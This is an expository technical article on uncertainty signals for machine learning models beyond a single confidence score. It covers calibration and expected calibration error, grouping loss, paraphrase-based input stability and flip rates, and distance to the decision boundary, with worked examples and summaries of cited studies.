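# Uncertainty signals beyond a single confidence score: input stability, distance from the training data and sensitivity to change

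## What a single confidence score leaves out

A user usually cannot tell directly whether a given output of a machine learning model is wrong. The field of uncertainty quantification tries to supply this information. Its best-known product is the confidence score, a single number meant as the probability that an output is correct. An image classifier can give one with a diagnosis, a language model with an answer, and a weather model with a forecast of rain. Researchers have also built signals that measure how an output reacts to changes in the input, how far the input lies from the training data, and how much the output depends on chance factors in training. These signals are useful because two outputs with the same score can differ widely in how likely they are to be right and in what a user could do about the uncertainty.

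### Where the score comes from

A classifier computes a number for each possible class and rescales these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The largest probability usually serves as the confidence score. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons to treat this score with caution. Training aims mainly at accurate outputs, so a prediction scored at 99.9% isn't guaranteed to be more likely to be right than one scored at 95%. The rescaling also doesn't allow for an answer of "none of the above". Their example is a classifier that reads handwritten zip codes and is given an image of a bug splattered across the page. It still has to divide a total probability of one among the ten digits, so some digit will get the highest score.

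A language model builds text out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, one can read off the probability of the letter B. Longer answers are harder to score this way because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a token-level probability therefore mixes variation in phrasing with doubt about the answer. Companies selling access to frontier models also often withhold the token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

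One can also ask the model for a number. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared three ways of asking whether a given answer is correct: reading the probability of the token "true", requesting a percentage, and offering seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The resulting scores depend partly on things unrelated to whether the answer is true. The same answer scored higher when the conversation presented it as the model's own than when it appeared in the user's message. Across six open models, the average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the way of asking. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes testing for this kind of fragility by holding the answer fixed, varying only the instructions and measuring the spread of the scores.

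### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model is calibrated, 90% of the outputs it scores at 0.9 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N outputs into bins by their score, often ten bins of equal width, and takes in each bin b the gap between the share of correct outputs and the mean score. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs n in each bin:

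$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean score}_b\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. The ECE was far from zero in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least an even chance of resolving, then dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly formulated. The model's mean stated probability for the remaining 87 was 0.617, and it solved nine (10.3%). The largest bin held 42 problems with stated probabilities between 0.50 and 0.59. Their mean was 0.525 and the model solved 4.8% of them, so this bin contributes a gap of 0.477 with a weight of 42/87. The ECE across all five bins was 0.513.

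The solved problem still had the higher score in about 71% of random pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, counting ties as half. That figure is rough because there were only nine successes, but it shows that a score can rank outputs fairly well even when its values are badly wrong.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can also make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration on the answer-token probabilities of their six models before and after this tuning. Average accuracy rose, but average ECE went from about 0.06 to 0.22 in the usual chat format. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that raw models were well calibrated over the meanings of their short answers, while a model tuned by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was not.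 Raw models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned at length before answering.

ECE changes with the choice of bins, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues preferred the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). On their 200 multiple-choice questions, five of 15 frontier models did worse than 0.1875, the expected result of guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence every time. They also report that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak because the two models have the same Brier score after rounding (0.103), and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

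A deeper problem is that ECE averages over many outputs. A model that gave every output a confidence of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### What a calibrated score can hide

Suppose that 1,000 outputs all score 0.9 and 900 of them are correct, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Rewording each input changes 200 of the outputs and leaves 800 the same. Of the 800 stable outputs, 760 are correct (95%), compared with 140 of the 200 unstable ones (70%). The error rate is therefore six times as high in the unstable group, and 0.9 now looks too low for the stable outputs and too high for the unstable ones.

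Stability provides information that the confidence score lacks, but it does not cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones here. Forty of the 100 errors are among the stable outputs, and a user who rejected every unstable output would discard 140 correct answers.

The figures are invented, but the phenomenon has a name and a theory. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer. Sixty per cent of the group do have cancer, yet the group may consist of one half in which everybody has it and another half in which 20% do. They distinguish the confidence score S, the calibrated score C (the actual frequency among all cases with score S) and the true probability Q for the individual case. With Y for the outcome, the expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

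$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The middle term, the grouping loss, is the penalty for giving unlike cases the same score. If the outputs within each group, stable and unstable, are alike, the example above gives 0.09 = 0 + 0.01 + 0.08. Replacing the single score of 0.9 with 0.95 for the stable group and 0.70 for the unstable group would remove the grouping loss, but ECE would not improve because it was already zero.

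Q can't be observed directly, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by dividing the cases that share a score into regions and checking whether accuracy differs between them. They tested 15 image classifiers this way and found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those used in training. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and origami of the same objects, and it remained after recalibration, the standard method of adjusting scores to match observed frequencies. A text classifier also had grouping loss on topics absent from its training, with no evidence of any on familiar topics. The differences in accuracy that a calibrated score hides therefore seem to be largest on unfamiliar inputs, where a user would most want to see them.

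Jawad and Caragea (2026) found in *CaliDist* that less stable outputs are also less accurate, at least for language models on classification tasks. They added misleading hints to the prompts, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and recorded how often the output changed. Outputs that rarely changed were often more than 80 to 90% accurate, and accuracy dropped sharply as instability rose. A misleading hint is a harsher test than a harmless rewording, so these results support the direction of the invented example but not its exact figures.

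### Questions that remain open

A user may want to know the input stability of a model, which is how far its output stays the same, on average, when someone varies the input in ways that should not matter. Accuracy figures are a poor measure of it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased questions to 13 language models. Overall accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Yet up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results.

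Sensitivity to change describes the smallest change to the input that would reverse the output, and where in the input it must occur. A loan decision might stay the same across a hundred rewordings of the application and still flip if the stated income were 1% higher. Input stability describes how the output responds to typical variation, so a good result on either measure does not guarantee a good result on the other.

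A single confidence score also leaves out distributional deviation, which is how far an input lies from the training data. Rudner and Toner mention a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then driven through a Boston winter. Its confidence scores may have been well calibrated in San Francisco, but they are not guaranteed to stay calibrated in snow. A related signal, local fit, is how accurate the model is on known cases similar to the current one. An input close to the training data can still have poor local fit, because some familiar cases are difficult.

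Finally, a single confidence score leaves out model disagreement, which is how far the output would differ if developers had trained the model on another sample, with another random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training) or by another method. Developers often estimate it by training several models, called an ensemble, and comparing their predictions. Rudner and Toner warn that all members of an ensemble can give the same wrong answer, so agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is correct than it may seem.

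### Ambiguity and knowledge gaps

These questions concern how the output would change under other conditions. Another question is where the uncertainty comes from. It can come from ambiguity, when the input has more than one right answer or reading, or from a gap in the model's knowledge, which more or better training data could remove. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, though "aleatoric" also covers noise in the data.

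A model can be uncertain for different reasons, which call for different responses. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) presents 539 sets of three related questions designed to tell these reasons apart. One question in each set has a single right answer, so uncertainty suggests missing knowledge, and the system should look the answer up or decline. Another accepts any of several answers, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and the system could offer more than one. The third lacks a detail needed to answer it, so the system should ask for clarification. A single low confidence score would not tell a user which of these responses was appropriate. The three open language models in the study answered 65 to 69% of the single-answer questions correctly. When a question was underspecified, they overwhelmingly picked one reading and answered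 with apparent confidence.

Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between the two sources of uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variation can fall on either side depending on the type of model and the features it receives. For a model that receives only a patient's age, differences in disease between people of the same age are noise. If the model also receives a blood test result, it can learn to predict some of those differences.

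### Splitting the uncertainty of several predictions

With several predictions for the same input, a simple formula separates the doubt within each prediction from the differences between them. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. For two classes it peaks at 0.693 when both have one half. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Averaging the predictions of M models class by class gives a combined prediction, written with a bar, whose entropy has two components:

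$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{entropy of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

In information theory D is an estimate of the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters, that is, of how much learning the right parameters would tell one about the answer. It can never be negative, and it is zero only when all the predictions coincide. Three pairs of predictions show how it behaves:

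| Two predictions | Their average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

A user who sees only the average of two models' predictions gets 50% whether the models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) or both predict (0.5, 0.5). In the first case, each model is fairly sure but they contradict each other, and this disagreement accounts for 0.37 nats of the total entropy. At least one model must have learned something wrong, and more training examples of this kind might correct it. In the second case, the models don't disagree, and the standard interpretation is that the input itself is ambiguous. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that developers who pick the examples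 with the highest total entropy for experts to label can waste effort on cases that no amount of labelling would resolve.

A small D does not rule out a large knowledge gap. Two models that have learned nothing about a case may both give even odds, which makes D zero. The pair in the middle row favours opposite classes, yet its disagreement is only 0.02 nats. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identify several such incoherencies and question whether total uncertainty divides into two additive parts at all. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance instead of entropy, partly because mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. The switch changes little for the pairs in the table. Disagreement makes up 4% of the total in the middle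 row with variance, against 3% with entropy, and is still zero for two predictions of even odds. D is best read as the amount by which these particular models differ, and as evidence of a knowledge gap only when it is large.

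## Input stability: does the answer survive harmless variation?

Input stability compares one model's outputs on several versions of an input that should all have the same answer, whereas model disagreement compares several models on one input. If a model answers "yes" to a question about a contract and "no" to the same question in other words, one answer must be wrong, and a user can discover this without knowing any law. The method needs only the outputs, so it works with commercial models whose owners withhold the token probabilities.

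Such reversals are common. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports how language models answered multiple-choice questions in six wordings, the original and five paraphrases. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15 to 30% of the questions.

### From varied inputs to a number

The first step is to choose variations that should not change the right answer. For text, these can be paraphrases, reordered answer options or an added irrelevant sentence. For an image, one can shift the crop by a few pixels. For a table of medical readings, one can add noise about as large as the instrument's own error, much as weather services run a forecast from slightly different starting conditions. The judgement that a variation is harmless can be mistaken, for example if a tighter crop of an X-ray cuts off the tumour.

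Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version for language models in *SPUQ* ("sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification"). They had ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt, added meaningless characters such as extra question marks, or swapped the system message (the standing instruction that precedes the user's prompt) for a similar one. In one example, GPT-3 was asked "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" and wrongly answered "no" with a probability of 92%. Four paraphrases then produced two "yes" and two "no" answers, each with a probability between 83% and 97%. Because the probability was high for every wording, only comparing the answers showed the problem.

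After running the model on each variation, researchers group the answers that mean the same thing. A simple rule can treat 26 and 26.00 as equal. For free text, researchers often use a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" are mistakenly put in different groups, the model appears unstable even though its answer hasn't changed.

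We can use the groups to calculate a flip rate, which is the share of variations whose answer differs from the answer to the original input. We can also calculate an entropy by replacing the probabilities in the earlier formula with the observed share of each answer.

If the model's full probabilities are available, one can also compute an average divergence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define it as the expected distance between the model's output distribution for the original input x and its distribution for a varied input. With k variations, the estimate is

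$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

where d can be, for example, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a rewording moves the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, then d is 0.3, although "yes" remains the most likely answer. Average divergence therefore registers movement that the flip rate misses.

### What ten paraphrases can show

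Suppose ten paraphrases of a question give answer A six times, B three times and C once, and that the original wording gave A. The flip rate is 4/10 = 0.4. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

compared with zero if all ten had agreed and 1.10 if the three answers had been equally common. If the question has only one right answer and the paraphrases preserve its meaning, at least four of the ten answers are wrong.

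Either measure can change while the other stays the same. Had the original wording given B, the flip rate would be 0.7, but the entropy of the ten answers would still be 0.90. If six of the ten answers match the original and the other four agree with each other, the entropy is 0.67. If those four all differ, the entropy rises to 1.23, but the flip rate is 0.4 in both cases. The flip rate is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular answer, while entropy is more useful for telling whether the answers are split between two options or scattered across many.

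Ten runs give only a rough estimate of either number. If four of the ten answers flip, the 95% Wilson interval for the flip rate is about 0.17 to 0.69. With 40 flips in 100 runs, it would narrow to between 0.31 and 0.50. Complete agreement across a few runs is also weak evidence of stability. If the true flip rate were 0.4, five paraphrases would all agree with the original about 8% of the time.

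These calculations also assume that the paraphrases are independent draws. Ten rewordings that a chatbot writes in response to a single request may closely resemble each other, and would then provide less information than ten independent ones.

### Repeating the same prompt

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers across runs. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used this variation as an uncertainty signal. They ran 130 prompts five times on each of four models and computed the entropy of each set of five final answers.

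Arana and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well entropy separated wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made few errors, so its 95% interval is wide and almost reaches chance (0.51 to 0.77). The signal is coarse because five answers can split in only seven ways, from full agreement to five different answers. Arana and colleagues consider the distinction between full agreement and any disagreement the most informative part of the signal.

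Repeating a question measures only sampling randomness, which is how the model spreads its probability over answers to one particular wording. GPT-3 gave "no" a probability of 92% on the original Jay-Z question, so asking that question again would nearly always have produced the same wrong answer.

If we apply the previous section's formula to wordings instead of models, the average entropy measures the sampling randomness within each wording, and the disagreement D measures the effect of changing the wording. Suppose one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, as in the first row of the earlier table. D is then 0.368 nats, but someone who prompts the model repeatedly with only one wording will miss this disagreement.

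The ten-paraphrase example mixes these two sources because each paraphrase received only one answer. Some of the four flips might have occurred without any rewording. To find out, one can run the original prompt ten times as a control, or lower the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of tokens.

### What varied inputs add

If repetition and rewording measure different things, a user with a limited budget has to decide how to divide it. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this directly. They fixed the number of answers at six or twelve and divided them among different numbers of paraphrases. They then converted each answer into a vector and used the total spread of the vectors to predict errors. These are the AUROC values for GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets, averaged over five runs:

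| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

One answer to each of six wordings did at least as well as twelve answers to a single wording. The benefit depended on the model. With twelve answers in total on TriviaQA, moving from one wording to six raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the raw version. This fits the earlier evidence that instruction tuning damages calibration, and suggests that part of the damage is a dependence on wording.

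Cox and colleagues also split the spread into a part within wordings and a part between them. With two wordings and six answers to each, the part between wordings made up 38% of the total for the chat model and 34% for the raw one. They calculate that a model unaffected by wording would show about 17%, because averages of six random answers differ by chance. These models are all old, and the size of the effect may have changed since.

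Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question intact and put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" precedes an arithmetic problem about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace. They collect 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to prompts with added sentences, then measure the distance between the two sets. Their score, cross-contextual consistency (C3), is one minus this distance after rescaling it to lie between zero and one:

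$$\text{C3} = 1 - \text{distance}(\text{answers to the original},\ \text{answers with added sentences})$$

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set.

They compared C3 with agreement among repeated answers and with agreement across paraphrases. The AUROC values below are averages over 16 models:

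| Task | Repeated prompt | Paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Computer code (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

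C3 had the highest average on every task, but its lead over simple repetition was between 0.015 and 0.079, and C3 requires a second set of answers. Its advantage in calibration was clearer. On SimpleQA, where most models do badly, its expected calibration error was 0.166, compared with 0.393 for repetition.

The averages also hide large differences between the 16 models, none of which is among today's strongest. On the statistics questions, C3's AUROC ranged from 0.49 (no better than chance) to 0.79, and repetition did better than C3 for four of the models.

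C3 would be 1 even for a model that split 50/50 between two answers, if it did so both with and without the added sentence, because the two distributions would be identical. C3 is meant to isolate the effect of context, so a user would also want to see how scattered the original answers are.

Wu and colleagues checked whether their added sentences were harmless by counting correct answers with and without them. Across 26 models on the statistics questions, the differences centred on zero, so the sentences did not systematically help or hurt. They acknowledge that this cannot prove every sentence neutral. They also discarded candidate sentences that were too similar to earlier ones.

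Cox and colleagues found that paraphrasing worked better than repetition, but Wu and colleagues found that it did worse on all six tasks. Wu and colleagues blame paraphrases that alter the meaning. That explanation is plausible but not established, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and ways of comparing answers.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's outputs. SPUQ, which was given the original question and four rewordings, had a competitive AUROC, but it was lower than that of the best methods that sampled the unchanged question five times. Those methods compared answers with a natural language inference model, whereas SPUQ uses overall textual similarity, so the difference may reflect how the methods compare answers as much as whether they reword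 the question.

Gao and colleagues reported that SPUQ halved expected calibration error (ECE) on average across five models and four datasets. Rewording was only part of the cause, because they also varied the sampling temperature and chose the settings that gave the lowest ECE on 30 trial examples. They found that the benefit levelled off at about five variations.

Testing even a few variations can be slow. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a method using six versions of each input was 23 to 83 times slower than a single run. The slowdown is much more than sixfold because a model also has to write the paraphrases. That delay may be acceptable for a medical question but far too long for a search suggestion.

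### When the variation changes the question

A flip counts against the model only if the two inputs have the same correct answer. If one paraphrase in ten alters the meaning enough to change the correct answer, a model that makes no mistakes will show a flip rate of 0.1. The user would mistake the paraphraser's errors for unreliability in the model.

SPUQ reduces the problem by giving less weight to paraphrases that stray far from the original. Its score is

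$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here s is the similarity between the original answer and the answer to variation i, and the weight w is the similarity between the original prompt and that variation. If all weights are equal and s is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, c is one minus the flip rate, which gives 0.5 for the Jay-Z question. The weights reduce the influence of clumsy paraphrases that share little with the original, but they help less when a variation changes the meaning while keeping the same words, as with "Did Smith sue Jones?" and "Did Jones sue Smith?"

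A paraphrase can also make an output look more stable than it should. Someone who asks "Where is the nearest bank?" might mean a place to withdraw money or the edge of a river. If a language model rewrites the question as "Where is the nearest branch of a bank?", only the first meaning remains, and all later answers will assume it.

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) reports evidence of this effect from a test of identifying ambiguous questions. Simple rewriting that did not interpret the text gave an AUROC of 0.708. When a language model wrote the paraphrases instead, AUROC fell to 0.637, and measured uncertainty dropped below its level without any input variation. Fluent paraphrases therefore work poorly for detecting ambiguity, even if they are good enough for finding unstable answers to clear questions.

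Some inputs have no useful paraphrase. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which presents another method based on varied inputs, excluded items such as "Which of the following statements is true?" and bare mathematical expressions from its experiments. Scoring the stability of such items would require another kind of variation, such as reordering the answer options.

### When the variation is unlike the training data

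A variation that doesn't change the correct answer can still produce a kind of input the model never saw in training. If the output then changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than a weakness in the original answer.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how well a model's probabilities are calibrated on altered inputs. They studied explanation methods that hide parts of an input to find out which parts matter, but poor calibration on altered inputs could also affect a stability test that masks or blurs an image. They replaced parts of images with zeros or blurred them, and replaced values in tables with the column average. For each degree of alteration, they calculated the gap between the model's probabilities and the observed frequencies, using a measure based on Kullback-Leibler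 divergence that, like ECE, is zero for perfect calibration.

Across four image models, the largest gap ranged from 0.04 to 0.42. For some models, it depended heavily on the type of alteration. For a vision transformer, a common kind of image classifier, the largest gap was 0.262 when the alteration used zeros and 0.037 when it used blurring. A user who measured the same photograph's average divergence with zeros and then with blurring could therefore get quite different impressions of its stability.

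Ordinary recalibration, which divides the model's raw scores by a single constant fitted on unaltered data, was not a reliable fix. It raised the vision transformer's largest gap with zeros from 0.262 to 0.306, though it helped the other three image models. It also worsened the largest gap in seven of eight tests on tabular data.

Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, fits a separate constant for each degree of alteration. It cut the vision transformer's largest gap with zeros to 0.008 and reduced the largest gap by 80 to 97% across all the image tests.

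ReCalX can repair measures that depend on probabilities, such as average divergence. It cannot change the flip rate, because it divides all of an output's raw scores by the same constant, which doesn't change which class scores highest. Half-blanked images that cause flips will therefore still cause them after recalibration. It is safer to use variations that could have occurred naturally, such as a slightly different camera angle or a reading within the instrument's margin of error.

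### Stable wrong answers

A stable answer can still be wrong, because the flip rate is calculated without reference to the correct answer. A classifier that labels every mole as benign, for example, has a flip rate of zero but misses every cancer. When a question has one right answer, a flip between equivalent wordings proves that the model got at least one of them wrong. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because the model can repeat a misconception that was common in its training data however the question is worded.

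Wu and colleagues found such cases by averaging accuracy and consistency across their 16 models for each question. In the statistics test, a sizeable group of questions had low accuracy and high consistency, which suggests that several models make the same errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on cases where a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

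Reasoning before answering, which many language models now do, may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks, changing only whether each model's reasoning mode was on or off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions without a fixed list of options, the models produced only 43 to 65% as many distinct answers as without reasoning. Agreement among repeated answers can therefore rise without those answers being right. The experiments repeated the same prompts, so they don't directly show that wrong answers also become more stable under rewording.

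*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models with similar scores on a medical benchmark, those that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. This is a warning against choosing a model for its consistency. Since the association holds between models and not within a single one, it does not mean that a doctor should distrust a particular answer because it is stable.

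Varying the input cannot reveal an error that the model repeats for every variation. To catch such errors, a user needs information from outside the model, such as a reference source, a different model or known outcomes for similar cases.

### Long texts and sequences of actions

Two runs of a language model will almost never produce the same 500-word report, so the flip rate of a long text would be close to one even if every version were accurate. A measure of agreement for long texts therefore has to allow for partial matches.

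SPUQ does this through its similarity s, which can take any value between zero and one. On news summaries, its ECE was 0.214 for GPT-3 and 0.209 for ChatGPT, about half the 0.393 and 0.406 from repeating the prompt. However, overall similarity can miss the errors that matter most. For example, two summaries of a court case may share almost all their words but differ on who won. Wang and Zhang suggest this is why natural language inference did better than overall similarity in their benchmark, since it can detect a conflict over a single name, date or quantity.

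Splitting the text into claims and scoring each one shows the reader which claims to check. If 18 of a biography's 20 claims appear in every version and the other two change between versions, a single score of 0.9 for the whole text doesn't identify those two. The comparison must also distinguish contradicted claims from missing ones, since a shorter version may leave out the subject's place of birth without contradicting it.

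In agents, which use a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions such as searching files or sending messages, early differences also affect later steps. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a misread instruction can propagate through later actions and grow in importance. Even small instabilities add up. If rewording the instruction had an independent 2% chance of changing each of 20 actions, about a third of runs would differ in at least one action.

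When a variation makes an agent fail, it is hard to tell why from the final result alone. *AgentPerturb* (2026) lists several stages at which a variation can turn success into failure, including interpreting the request, selecting the relevant context and using tools. In its experiments on professional and software tasks, which part of the interaction the researchers altered mattered more than the kind of alteration. A stability test that rewords only the user's request could therefore miss an agent's sensitivity to small changes elsewhere.

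Comparing full sequences of actions has the opposite drawback, because an agent can often reach the same result by several routes. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) offers a compromise, based on 108 tasks that 22 models each attempted three times. For each task, the researchers identified the tools used in more than half of the successful runs across all models. One can then compare a new run with this set, ignoring harmless differences in the order or number of steps. This requires a record of successful runs, which an unfamiliar task will not have.

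Without such a record, one can compare what each run changed, such as which files were modified, which customer received a refund and how much it was. The test runs should take place in a copy of the real environment, since an agent tested on ten wordings of the same refund request may otherwise issue the refund ten times.

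## Sensitivity: how small a change would reverse the output?

Sensitivity to change concerns the smallest input change that would reverse the output, however unlikely that change is, whereas input stability concerns typical variations. Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if income and savings both exceed fixed limits, and both figures contain independent, normally distributed errors. Anna is one standard error above the income limit and far above the savings limit. Ben is one standard error above both. The smallest change that would reverse the approval is one standard error for both applicants. But random errors would reverse Anna's approval 16% of the time and Ben's 29% of the time, because Ben can fall below either limit.

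*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) uses a rule of this shape to show that the distance to the nearest reversal is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary errors. A case close to a narrow region of the opposite class can also have the same chance of reversal as a case farther from a wide one.

The gap between the two measures grows with the number of input values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the model behaves almost linearly around this image, random noise typically shifts its score about 1/55 as much (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072) as a change of the same total size in the worst direction. The output can therefore stay the same through thousands of noise tests even when a very small change in the worst direction would reverse it. Attackers exploit this with adversarial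 examples, which are inputs they alter, often invisibly, to make a model err.

### Distance to the decision boundary

For a model with two classes, the log-odds g(x) = ln(p/(1 − p)) are positive when the model favours the class with probability p and negative when it favours the other one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where g is zero and both classes have a probability of 0.5. The gradient of g lists how fast the log-odds rise with each input feature, so for a small change δ

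$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x)\cdot\delta$$

To reach the boundary, the last term has to cancel g(x). A change of a given length has the largest effect when it points along the gradient (or directly against it), and its effect is then its length times the length of the gradient. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has the length

$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert}$$

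At a probability of 0.9, the log-odds are ln 9 = 2.20. The boundary is 4.4 units away if the gradient has a length of 0.5, and 0.27 units away if it has a length of 8. Two outputs with the same confidence score can therefore differ sixteenfold in how large a change would reverse them.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the same formula for any pair of classes, with g as the difference between their raw scores. A model with many classes needs one calculation for each class other than the predicted one, and the smallest result is the estimate.

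In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so every output with a probability of 0.9 is equally far from the boundary and the distance adds no information to the confidence score. In a nonlinear model, the gradient varies between inputs, so outputs with the same confidence score can be at different distances from the boundary. But *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) points out that the boundary between two classes is flat in a neural network's feature space, the set of values from which its last layer computes the scores. A distance measured there is closely tied to the confidence score, so measuring it in the original inputs adds more information.

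The formula assumes that the slope stays the same up to the boundary. Suppose the slope is 8 at the input but drops to 1 after a distance of 0.1. The log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.4 by that point and reach zero after another 1.4 units, so the boundary in this direction is 1.5 units away instead of the formula's 0.27. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives an exact expression for the distance in a chosen direction, with remainder terms for this curvature.

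*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the first-order formula significantly underestimated the distance to the decision boundary, except for inputs within 0.01 of it. Moving along the gradient until the output flipped gave a much better estimate, although the nearest boundary point can lie in another direction.

The result also depends on the units. If income is converted from thousands of dollars to dollars, the same raise counts as a distance a thousand times larger. Developers can avoid this by dividing each feature by its typical measurement error, so that a distance of 1 along any feature equals one typical error.

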